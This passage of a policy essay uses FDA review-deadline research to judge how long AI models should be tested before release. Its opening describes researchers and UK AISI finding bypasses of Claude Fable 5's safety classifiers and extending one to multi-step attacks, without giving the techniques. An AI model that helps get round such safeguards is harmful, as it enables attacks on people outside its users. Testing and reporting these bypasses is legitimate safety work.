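It's less clear whether longer tests of the safeguards would have found the bypass. The Amazon researchers needed at most a few days to find it, so a few more days with the right testers could have been enough. Other companies' reports to officials also suggest that the problem wasn't especially hard to find. But earlier testers had already spent thousands of hours, mostly looking for something else. Anthropic had asked many of them to make the model complete offensive hacking tasks, and it paid most attention to universal bypasses.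 A tester who got the model to do routine defensive work might not have thought it worth reporting.

More days with the same instructions could therefore have produced the same result. Before the launch, Anthropic and the government needed to agree on which failures would justify withholding the model. Reuters' source close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. A source quoted by Axios said only that officials had known about the launch and had not objected. If officials did have the model, a longer test would not have prevented a dispute over which results were dangerous.

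Both Anthropic and CNAS have since proposed ways to judge how severe a bypass is. Anthropic would consider how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. CNAS uses similar criteria and also considers whether the bypass works only for single questions or through a long task. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the company's first two criteria. It might score higher for ease of discovery, since several companies reported problems within days. Reviewers could still disagree about a combined score, but they would at least know what to look for.

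UK AISI's work on Fable 5 is a better example of testing that needed more time. AISI's technique worked on single questions within the first few hours, and AISI spent about two more days extending it to longer tasks. The model then sometimes carried out several steps of an attack, but AISI couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. The testers were still changing the technique when Anthropic released the model, and they thought the changes might work. AISI described its results as interim findings from a "compressed testing window".

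However, after three more weeks, Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had found a universal bypass, although expert researchers were still looking. That result is reassuring but limited, because the public could not use the model for most of those weeks. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

The launch also gave far more people a chance to test the model than any review could. If 100 million people had access to Fable 5 and one in 10,000 of them spent an hour trying to get past its safeguards, that would add up to 10,000 hours, probably more than all the testers spent before launch. After the model's return, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report new bypasses, so that it could learn about some before attackers used them. It has also promised US officials earlier access to its most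 advanced models and their safeguards.

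## What deadlines did to drug approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to review deadlines since 1992, long enough for researchers to follow the drugs it approved. The deadlines clearly changed the timing of its approvals. Researchers still disagree about whether they made its decisions worse, and FDA staff have published some of the main evidence that the decisions did not get worse.

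### Fees in exchange for target dates

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Critics complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about the ones it rejected. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees that the agency could spend on reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target times for its decisions.

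By 1997 the FDA had to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority status is for drugs that have no satisfactory alternative or that significantly improve on existing ones. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, it cut the standard target to 10 months, phased in by 2002, and kept the priority target at six months. Both sets of targets appear in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, a methods paper by Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007).

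The FDA can meet its deadline by approving an application, turning it down, or sending it back to the company for more work. The law puts pressure on the reviewer to act on time, but if the agency misses the date, the drug stays off the market until there is a decision.

Accounts of the penalty for missing the targets vary. According to the 2007 paper, Congress would not renew the fee programme, which expires every five years unless lawmakers extend it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the possible loss of tens of millions of dollars for staff. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that in 2008 the FDA's drug evaluation director, Janet Woodcock, called the deadlines "guidelines", and that a colleague had recently authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary.

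Even a small risk of losing the fees would have worried the agency, because the fees paid for about half of its spending on new drug reviews in 2008. By the 2014 fiscal year, they paid for more than 60% of the drug centre's review spending, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014).

The 90% rule also gives reviewers an incentive to set late applications aside. Suppose an office receives 20 standard applications in a year, so it can miss the deadline on two and still meet its target. Once an application is late, it counts as a miss whether the decision comes a day later or a year later, so the office improves its record more by working on an application whose deadline is approaching. If reviewers respond to this incentive, approvals should pile up just before the deadline and drop off after it.

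### Approvals piled up before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues looked for that pattern in 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the hazard of approval for each month of a review, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it hasn't already. A simple count of approvals would be misleading, because fewer drugs remain under review in later months. They also accounted for the size of the FDA's staff and for which large company had made the drug.

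For priority drugs under the six-month target, the hazard of approval was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and about 12 times as high as in month eight. Approvals continued after the deadline, and the hazard in month seven was more than half its level in month six.

The standard drugs provide a better test, because Congress moved their deadline. The table shows the hazard of approval relative to the study's baseline.

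| Month of review | Under the 12-month target | Under the 10-month target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the review deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. The difficulty of the drugs can't easily explain this shift, since difficult applications would have no reason to start taking exactly two months less. Approvals of standard drugs submitted before the law didn't pile up in either month. The drop in approvals was less sharp after the 10-month deadline than after the 12-month one, and it wasn't statistically significant in a comparison of month 10 with months 11 and 12.

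### The first safety study and its correction

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted safety withdrawals, dosage forms that companies stopped selling, and new black-box warnings, which are boxed warnings of a serious risk on a drug's label.

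They reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a black-box warning, compared with 3% of the others. Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA disputed this in a letter to the journal, and the agency pointed out errors in the data. The FDA had said its own records showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

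Carpenter admitted some of the errors, including leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA itself had missed "a whole bunch". He released his raw data with a 151-page memo and published corrected figures in July, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

| Version | Near-deadline drugs with a severe problem | Other drugs with a severe problem | Ratio |
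|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected, approvals from 1993 to 2005 | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Corrected, data extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

The difference remained after the correction but was much smaller in relative terms. The corrected data covered 88 near-deadline drugs and 226 others. Three per cent of 226 is about seven drugs and 5% is about 11, so a handful of missed warnings had made near-deadline drugs look almost five times as risky as the others, instead of three times. The rounded percentages imply an odds ratio of a little over 3, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 8. The first paper's separate odds ratios for withdrawals and warnings came from the uncorrected data, so the 2012 estimates are a better guide.

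### Withdrawals, warnings and alerts in the 2012 study

Carpenter and colleagues used 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 for the safety part of their 2012 study. They added safety alerts, which are the letters, press releases and advisories that warn doctors and patients about a drug. They had alert data only for the 247 drugs approved from 1996 onwards.

The table compares drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The intervals were calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

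| Later event | Estimate for near-deadline drugs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Discontinued dosage form | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 3.3 would raise a 5% chance of a black-box warning to about 15%. The figure for withdrawals is the most alarming but also the least certain, because the FDA rarely withdraws a drug. The result for discontinued forms could easily be due to chance, although the effect was clearer among standard drugs.

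These estimates adjust for the disease a drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year of submission. That is a lot to adjust for with a sample of 337 drugs spread across 137 diseases.

The researchers therefore also used matching, pairing near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times and dropping those that had no good match. Matching makes the result less dependent on the exact form of the statistical model, but it can only use recorded features of the drugs. Many, but not all, versions of the analysis showed significantly more safety problems among near-deadline drugs, and none showed significantly fewer.

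### Labels and outside advice

Haste may do more damage to the instructions on a drug's label than to the decision to approve it. The label lists the uses and doses the FDA has approved and warns about who shouldn't take the drug. Reviewers usually settle it last, close to the deadline. A drug that is safe for most people can still harm many patients if its label recommends too high a dose or leaves out a dangerous interaction.

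In a 2003 survey by the government's Office of the Inspector General, FDA staff worried that they had too little time at the end of a review. They and the inspectors thought the deadlines made it harder to consult outside advisers and encouraged the agency to rush drug labels.

Carpenter and colleagues found some support for this in drugs approved between 1986 and 2006. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that meets in public. Skipping the committee could easily affect the label. In a sample of 26 committee meetings about new drugs in 2008, every panel discussed the label, only two of them briefly.

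The link to the deadline itself is weaker. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline were less likely than others to have had a committee review, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two models. The agency may also have relied less on outsiders because the fees had paid for more in-house experts. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say they haven't tested whether rushed labels caused the later safety problems.

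### Whether hard cases drift towards the deadline

Drugs approved near the deadline could have more safety problems even if nobody rushed. Suppose 4% of straightforward drugs cause safety problems after FDA approval, while 14% of difficult drugs cause problems that no reviewer could have foreseen. If reviewers finish the straightforward drugs early and need nearly all the available time for the difficult ones, drugs approved near the deadline will be 3.5 times as likely to cause problems as those approved earlier. A longer deadline wouldn't prevent any of these problems, because more review time wouldn't reveal them.

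Carpenter's early work found fewer problems among drugs that missed the deadline than among those approved just before it. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the drugs that missed it should have had at least as many problems, since they took longest. He said in the Harvard Gazette that drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as those approved in the months after it. The 2012 study also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had taken equally long before the law existed, and again found more problems in the near-deadline group.

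Neither comparison is conclusive. A drug may miss its deadline for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a problem at the factory. Some of the late drugs had probably gone back to the company for more evidence, so they had an extra round of review. The comparison with older drugs is also weak because regulators have become better at detecting harm since those drugs were approved.

Later studies had mixed results. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biologics for a median of 11.7 years, and 23.6% of them had been approved near the review deadline, according to Healio (2017). Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among those drugs as among the rest (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), according to the abstract quoted in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Only three of the 123 events across all 222 drugs were withdrawals, and the others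 were black-box warnings and safety communications, so the study is weak evidence on whether deadlines led the FDA to approve drugs it should have rejected.

Downing's team also found signs that easy cases finish early. Drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others. The researchers suggested that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety and so get through faster, as KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports. This result and the near-deadline result come from the same statistical model, so the very quick approvals don't account for the near-deadline result.

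Approval just before a deadline is associated with 1.9 times as many safety events, and a shorter review with 0.46 times as many. Both apply to a priority drug approved just before its six-month deadline. If the two effects multiply, such a drug would have 1.9 × 0.46 = 0.87 times as many safety events as a drug with a longer review that finished well away from its deadline. The extra risk near the deadline would then be a concern mainly for standard drugs.

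FDA officials found no link between approval deadlines and later safety problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 new drugs submitted from November 1997 and launched before 2010. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received boxed warnings. Neither outcome was more common among drugs approved close to the target date. The officials concluded that reviewers couldn't have foreseen these problems from the data they had.

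That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. At most 41 of the drugs had a problem. If about a quarter of the 219 were approved near the deadline, a study of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds roughly half the time. The officials were also judging their own agency's work, although their access to its internal records probably gave them better data than outsiders had.

The study did find that priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely to get a black-box warning later. But priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable" (quoted in Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*), so the difference may not be due to their shorter review.

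Together, the studies suggest that drugs approved close to a deadline have had perhaps twice as many safety problems as others. Hard cases probably explain part of that difference. The late approvals are the best reason to think that haste explains some of it too, but nobody has managed to measure how much.

### Deadlines that nobody imposed

If haste causes harm, it should do so whether the pressure comes from the law or from the calendar. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.6% of all approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

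As far as the researchers knew, no regulator in the study had a formal December target. The FDA's reporting year ends in September. They think officials, like other people, were finishing outstanding work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs. The estimate is about 18% in Europe (95% interval 6% to 32%) and about 23% in the United States, though the American estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Drugs approved in unusually busy Decembers had even more reports, about 10% more when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher.

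Cohen and colleagues also checked whether regulators were leaving their hardest cases until the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked, and differences in disease, priority status and the size of the American market didn't explain the result either. Hard cases are therefore a less likely explanation for December approvals than for approvals at a formal deadline, though a drug can be difficult in ways these measures miss.

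Another of their tests is harder to fit with the idea that haste caused the harm. To check whether companies were timing their applications to get a careless December review, they looked at American drugs whose formal target date fell in December. These drugs had no more reports of harm than others, which suggests companies weren't doing this. But drugs due in December are presumably more likely to be decided in December, so if rushed December reviews caused harm, at least some of it should have shown up in this group.

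The researchers estimate that December's rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. For the lowest figure, they start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 reports of harm per drug. A 20% increase gives roughly 18,500 extra reports, of which about 7.6% would involve a death. This treats every extra report of a death as a death caused by the drug, although a report is only evidence that somebody suspected the drug. Many real cases also go unreported, so the true number could be higher or lower.

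The researchers propose limiting how many drugs a regulator can approve in one month, or reviewing rushed approvals again in January, before the drugs go on sale. Either measure would delay some good drugs as well as bad ones. The researchers accept that faster review might help patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious. They could count reports of harm but not the patients the drugs helped.

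### Faster reviews in general

A deadline can also affect safety by making the whole review shorter, even if nobody rushes at the end. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, counted serious reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. She adjusted for how widely doctors used each drug, how ill and how old the patients were, and whether the drug had already been on sale abroad. Drugs with faster reviews had more serious reactions, including more that led to hospital stays and deaths. After she adjusted for review speed, the fee programme made little further difference, which suggests that the danger came from the speed rather than from the agency's financial dependence on the companies it regulates.

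Olson's result seems to conflict with Downing's finding that the quickest reviews had the fewest safety events. But Olson counted reactions in patients, while Downing's team counted actions by the FDA, which can take years. The studies also covered mostly different drugs, and Olson's included many from the first years of the law, when the agency was still learning to work faster.

Other researchers compared drugs approved before and after 1992. In 2014, Frank and colleagues found that new black-box warnings and safety withdrawals had become more common under the law (discussed in The BMJ by Wolfe, 2014). An earlier study, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues), had found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. Most of its authors were FDA economists, including Nardinelli, who had also criticised Carpenter's work.

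Comparisons like these are weak evidence about the effect of deadlines, because the drugs also changed after 1992, as did the FDA's methods for detecting harm and its willingness to issue warnings. The older drugs had also been on sale for longer, so there had been more time to discover what was wrong with them. Comparing drugs approved at different points under the same law avoids most of these problems.

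### The value of earlier access

Patients also benefited from the law, because they got useful drugs sooner. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* reports that reviews became about 50% faster. Counts of withdrawals and warnings don't include the patients who would have died or stayed ill while a good drug waited for approval.

The most ambitious attempt to weigh the benefits of earlier access against the harm from unsafe drugs is *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005). It estimated that earlier access saved between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took at most 56,000. The 56,000 figure attributes every drug withdrawal since 1992 to the law and assumes that none of the withdrawn drugs had helped anyone. By these estimates, earlier access saved at least three times as many years of life as unsafe drugs took.

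The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the researchers converted the law's estimated economic gains into years of life rather than counting people the drugs had saved. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* puts the gain at $11–13 billion for drug companies and $5–19 billion for consumers, or $18–31 billion in total. Dividing the total by $100,000 per year of life gives exactly the researchers' 180,000 to 310,000 years, so the estimate seems to include the companies' profits. At the same rate, the consumers' share alone converts to 50,000 to 190,000 years. The lower figure is slightly less than the 56,000 years that patients might have lost in the worst case.

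That worst case covers only drugs that were later withdrawn, so it may also miss the harm a hurried label can do to people who take a drug that stays on the market. Still, 56,000 is an extreme assumption for the withdrawn drugs, and the middle of the range for consumers is about twice as high, so the law as a whole probably did more good than harm.

That doesn't mean the deadlines did more good than harm. The law also brought in money, and the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. More reviewers can finish sooner without doing less work on each drug. We can't tell from these studies how much faster the FDA would have become if Congress had given it the money without the deadlines.

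### The record up to 2026

Safety problems have continued to appear long after approval. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a December 2025 study in which Doernberg and colleagues followed 560 drugs and biologics approved between 2001 and 2019. About 23% had at least one safety action by the end of 2024, though only 1.4% were withdrawn for safety reasons.

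Among 260 of the more recent drugs, those that took more than 400 days to review had their first safety action much sooner than the others. That fits the idea that drugs that are hard to assess take longer to review and have more safety problems, however much time the reviewers have. But drugs in two of the FDA's programmes to speed up promising treatments also had earlier safety actions. Some of those drugs reach the market with more limited evidence, so problems may appear only when many people start taking them.

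The study was mainly about a 2007 law that gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale, including the power to order further studies and label changes. The law didn't significantly change the time to the first safety action overall. Among the 91 drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The FDA may have become quicker to act on early problems, although the study wasn't designed to show what caused the change.

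The FDA has since started a national priority voucher programme, announced in June 2025, under which it aims to decide on selected drugs within one to two months. That is less than half the time that priority drugs normally get, and it will be years before anyone can say whether drugs approved this way are less safe. In Downing's study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, so many of the problems with drugs approved at the end of 2025 may not appear until about 2030.

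The small number of voucher drugs will make the answer harder to find. Suppose 10% of ordinary drugs have a serious problem within a few years, and a two-month review doubles that rate. Among 30 voucher drugs, researchers would expect six with problems instead of three, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The FDA also chooses which drugs get a voucher, so researchers will again have to work out whether any difference comes from the speed of the review or from the drugs themselves.

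## Which lessons from drug review carry over to AI models

The FDA's experience is useful for AI only where the two kinds of review are alike. Some writers think drug approval is worth copying. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for the most advanced AI models, under which a model would stay off the market until a regulator approved it. But the paper doesn't suggest starting immediately. Seven of its ten recommendations are steps it describes as necessary before a government could use such a system.

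Daniel Carpenter, who led the main studies of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug-style approval would fit AI poorly if applied simply, partly because it's hard to define the product the regulator would be approving.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Dario Amodei, compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, but uses the Federal Aviation Administration as its template for regulation. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. He also warns that the FDA is too slow for the number of new drugs AI may help invent.

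The Trump administration has rejected licensing, at least in its official policy. In an executive order published in the Federal Register, it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

This argument is mostly about whether officials should be able to stop a release. Other parts of drug review, such as the rules for when the review period starts and pauses, could work with or without that power.

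### Where drugs and AI models differ

A company has normally finished a drug's main trials before it asks the FDA for approval, and the reviewers spend their time examining the results. According to Anthropic's essay, a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory process, so a 10-month review is about a ninth of the total.

Reviewers of AI models have to produce much of the evidence themselves during the review, so if they are rushed, they may never run some of the tests. If a rushed FDA reviewer misreads a trial, the trial still exists and someone else can read it later. A tight deadline could therefore do more damage in AI review than it seems to have done in drug review, though we can't estimate how much more from the drug studies.

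This difference supports a longer window, or a rule requiring the developer to do more of the testing before the window opens. The second option would delay the release less, but reviewers would have to rely more on the developer's results. The FDA has some protection against selective evidence, and AI reviewers would need similar rights. The US regulation *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the eCFR, lets the agency refuse approval if a company leaves out a study it sponsored without explaining why, or won't let inspectors see relevant records.

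A drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, while many tests of an AI model's hacking ability finish within hours or days. The lessons from drug review therefore don't imply that an AI review should last as long as drug development.

Drugs also change less after approval than AI models do after release. A manufacturer changing an approved drug has to follow the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application). If the change has a substantial potential to make the drug less safe or effective, the company needs approval before selling the new version. For a moderate change, it usually has to give the FDA 30 days' notice. It can describe a minor change in its next annual report.

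AI regulators could sort a developer's updates in a similar way. Further training that made a model much better at hacking would need a new review, but a change to the app's colour would not. The drug rules also let a manufacturer strengthen a warning on the label as soon as the FDA receives notice. Similarly, a developer should be able to tighten its safeguards immediately, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Claude Fable 5.

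A drug manufacturer can agree on tests with the FDA in advance, then use a less demanding procedure for any later change that passes them. A similar arrangement would suit AI developers, who update their products far more often than drug companies do.

But these rules apply only to changes the manufacturer makes. Outsiders can build a new scaffold for a model or fine-tune a copy of it without telling anyone. This difference supports scheduled retests rather than a longer first review. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding that a model can't break into a company network might hold only for the scaffolds available that month.

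A newer model can come out before a long review ends, which is a reason for a shorter window. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 after 73 days, and a 10-month review would have lasted about four times as long. By the time reviewers finished, few customers might still have wanted the model.

The FDA judges whether a drug is safe for the uses on its proposed label. A general-purpose model has no such list, so reviewers have to decide which dangers to look for. Amodei's essay lists four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A short list makes a limited review more practical, but reviewers could miss a danger that isn't on it.

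Finally, a drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a model can be used to harm people who don't use it. If a drug with a million users seriously injured one in 10,000 of them, it would injure 100 people. If one in 10,000 of a model's million users each used it to attack a different hospital with 500 patients, the 100 attacks would put 50,000 patients at risk.

The possibility of harm on that scale justifies more testing before release if the testers look for misuse. It's also a reason to limit who gets the model. Drug regulators limit access too. Many drugs require a prescription, and the FDA notifies the Drug Enforcement Administration when a new drug appears to have a potential for abuse. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, which is closer to requiring a prescription than to lengthening a review.

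### Starting, pausing and extending the clock

The FDA has 60 days to decide whether a new drug application is complete enough to review. It can refuse an application that lacks required information or an English translation of foreign documents. The 180-day "filing clock" in the eCFR starts when those 60 days end, although the FDA and the company can agree to a different review period.

An AI review could begin with a much quicker check. Before the testing period began, reviewers would confirm that they had the version meant for release, a working connection, a copy without safeguards, enough computing power and the developer's own test results. This would have helped METR with GPT-4.5, when it spent its seven days testing an earlier checkpoint.

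Reviewers could misuse a completeness check to delay a model they disliked. The drug rules reduce this risk. If the FDA finds an application incomplete, the company can ask for a meeting and then insist that the FDA review the application as it stands. AI developers could have the same right, and the reviewers could publish a list of what was missing.

A company can also submit new material after the review has begun. Under the eCFR's *Amendments to an unapproved NDA, supplement, or resubmission*, a company that submits major new data in the last three months of a review agrees to a three-month extension. The review can be extended this way only once. The FDA can also put off reviewing the new data until the next round. An FDA manual allows the extension at any point in the review, and counts a major re-analysis of old studies as new material.

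Reviewers who accept a first batch of late data therefore have at least three months to study it. Three months is 30% of a 10-month review, and the same share of a 30-day AI review is nine days. A developer that sent a new checkpoint in the last nine days would thus extend the review by nine days, and reviewers could leave a second late checkpoint for a separate review. By contrast, SecureBio had to test two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in a total of eight days.

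Extensions can make a regulator's record look better than it is. The FDA approved 87% of novel drugs in the first round of review in 2015, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *User Fee Extensions Are Key To CDER's First Cycle Review Success*, which attributes the agency's efficiency partly to frequent extensions. Without them, the FDA might have refused many of those drugs at first. The extensions may have been good for patients, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how often the FDA needed more time.

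The European Medicines Agency (EMA) instead pauses its clock while the company answers questions. Its experts have up to 210 "active" days to assess a drug, according to the EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*. The first pause usually lasts three months and the second, if there is one, lasts one month. The company proposes how long it needs, and the EMA's scientific committee has to agree. The whole process usually takes about a year.

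Stopping the review clock during delays keeps reviewers from losing time to problems they didn't cause. Suppose an AI review lasts 20 business days, the connection to the model fails for three days, and the developer takes another five to answer a question. If the clock keeps running, the reviewers have only 12 full days. Stopping it gives them all 20 but moves the release back by eight business days, so the developer has a reason to fix the connection and answer quickly.

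In European drug reviews in 2022, stops took longer on average than the assessment itself, according to Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*. Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications* reports that some companies were applying with very early data and hoping to add the rest during a long stop. An AI developer could do the same by submitting a half-trained model to reserve a place in the queue. The completeness check and a limit on the length of each stop would each prevent some of this.

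Long stops also make the official number of days less informative. A reform of European drug law will cut the assessment from 210 days to 180, according to the EMA. If an assessment used all 210 days and the stops added another 210, cutting 30 days would shorten the whole process by only 7%.

### Refusals, fees and later studies

When the FDA won't approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter must describe every deficiency the agency has identified and, when possible, recommend fixes. If the company resubmits the application, a new review of two or six months begins, depending on how the FDA classifies the resubmission. The company can also withdraw the application or ask for a hearing.

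The FDA committed to issuing complete response letters as part of its performance goals under the fee programme, according to the Federal Register's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008). They replaced separate "approvable" and "not approvable" letters.

AI developers have no right to anything similar. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a source at Anthropic complained that officials had not explained the threat. A letter could have listed the requests that worried officials and the changes that would end the restrictions. Reviewers with no power to block a release could also write such a letter, and the developer could publish its answer, leaving out details that would help attackers.

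The letter would be less complete for AI than for drugs. Reviewers can list only the failures they have found. Retraining a model to fix one of them may create others, so a second review would have to repeat some of the tests the model had already passed.

Fees could pay for more reviewers of AI models, as they did for drugs at the FDA. Companies planning a large merger also pay a filing fee, which the two agencies that review mergers split equally, according to one of them, the Federal Trade Commission. Fees might shorten an AI review without reducing testing, as long as the extra staff could divide the work. A government could charge fees without adopting target dates like the FDA's.

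The FDA can also approve a drug and require the company to keep studying it. An older FDA manual lists four legal grounds for this. One is the "animal rule", which covers drugs that researchers can't ethically test for effectiveness in people, such as treatments for a deadly poison. AI reviewers similarly can't ask volunteers to build a real biological weapon with a model's help, so they have to use indirect evidence. It therefore makes sense to require more of it after release.

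For an AI model, the requirement might be a scheduled retest, with a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

### What happens if reviewers do nothing

Several American review periods last 30 days, but the default when reviewers take no action is very different for drug approval. The table compares these defaults.

| Clock | Length | How reviewers can stop it | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
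| Approval of a new drug | 6 or 10 months under the fee targets | Complete response letter | The drug stays off the market |
| Start of a drug trial | 30 days | Clinical hold | The trial may begin |
| Moderate change to an approved drug | Usually 30 days | Notice that the change needs approval or that information is missing | The company may sell the changed drug |
| Large merger | Usually 30 days | Request for more information, then a court order | The companies may merge |
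| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | No provision | The developer may release the model |

The review periods for drug trials and mergers resemble the 30-day preview of an AI model more closely than drug approval does. They are similar in length, and in both, officials have to judge a risk before the most important evidence exists. When a company first asks to test a drug on people, nobody knows how people will react to it. Officials who review a merger have to predict how it will affect competition. AI reviewers likewise have to predict how millions of people will use a model that few have tried.

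The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that the agency designed clinical holds for a system that "gives reviewers little time to decide". The FDA can impose a hold by telephone. The grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants and too little information to assess the risk, so a company can't benefit from submitting a sparse application. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold.

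The eCFR also requires the FDA to explain a hold in writing within 30 days, and to respond within 30 days after the company fully answers its concerns. If the FDA misses the second deadline, the trial still can't go ahead. The default is therefore to allow a trial until the FDA objects, and to forbid it after that. An AI rule could likewise let most models go out on time, but hold back any model with a specific, documented problem until someone fixed it.

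Merger review lets officials ask for more time without deciding that anything is wrong. Before the first 30 days end, the FTC or the Justice Department can send a "second request" for documents and data. The companies can't merge until they have substantially complied and a second waiting period, usually 30 days, has passed. Under the U.S. Code, only a court can extend the wait after that. Companies that think a request is unreasonable can complain to a senior official who isn't responsible for the case.

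Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier, shows how this could work for AI. Suppose its reviewers receive the final version on 21 March. If they find nothing worrying, the developer can release it on 20 April without waiting for permission. But on 15 April they see that Larch's hacking score is still rising, and they ask for fine-tuning access and the developer's own results. The developer supplies both on 25 April, and the reviewers have until 25 May. If they use all of that time, the review will have taken 65 days, including the 10 the developer spent answering the request.

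Few companies would face the longer wait if AI reviews followed the same pattern as merger reviews. According to an archived FTC page, the vast majority of mergers go ahead after the first review. Merging companies can also give officials more time by withdrawing their filing and resubmitting it within two business days, which restarts the 30 days and may spare them a second request, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), a legal guide.

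The law allows the government to challenge a merger at any time, even after the waiting period ends. That would be a sensible rule for AI as well. If reviewers miss a danger in 30 days, the government should still be able to act when someone finds it.

A permissive default is easier to defend for a drug trial than for the public launch of a model. Trial participants are relatively few and have agreed to take part. The company must report serious unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days of establishing that they are reportable, and the agency can suspend the trial. The trusted partners who get early access to an AI model are in a somewhat similar position, and the executive order's 30 days come before they get that access. But a drug that gets through its trials still needs approval before it goes on sale, while the executive order has no second review between the release to trusted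 partners and the release to the public.

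## Weighing another week of testing against the cost of delay

Another week of testing is worthwhile if the problems it is likely to reveal would do more harm after release than a week's delay would. Reviewers can also make this comparison daily. They estimate the chance that one more day will reveal something that changes the developer's decision, and multiply it by the harm they would prevent by learning it before release. They keep testing while the result exceeds the harm from a day's delay.

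### The stopping rule

On the discovery curve from software testing, $F(t)=a(1-e^{-bt})$, testers find a share $b$ of the remaining serious problems each day, out of a total of $a$. After $t$ days they are finding new problems at a rate of $abe^{-bt}$ a day. Let $D$ be the loss avoided by learning of a problem before release, and $c$ the cost of a day's delay. Another day of testing is worth exactly what it costs when

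$$abD\,e^{-bt}=c$$

Solving for $t$ gives the day on which to stop:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{b}\ln\!\left(\frac{abD}{c}\right)$$

If $abD$ is no bigger than $c$, even the first day of testing isn't worth the delay, and the rule recommends immediate release.

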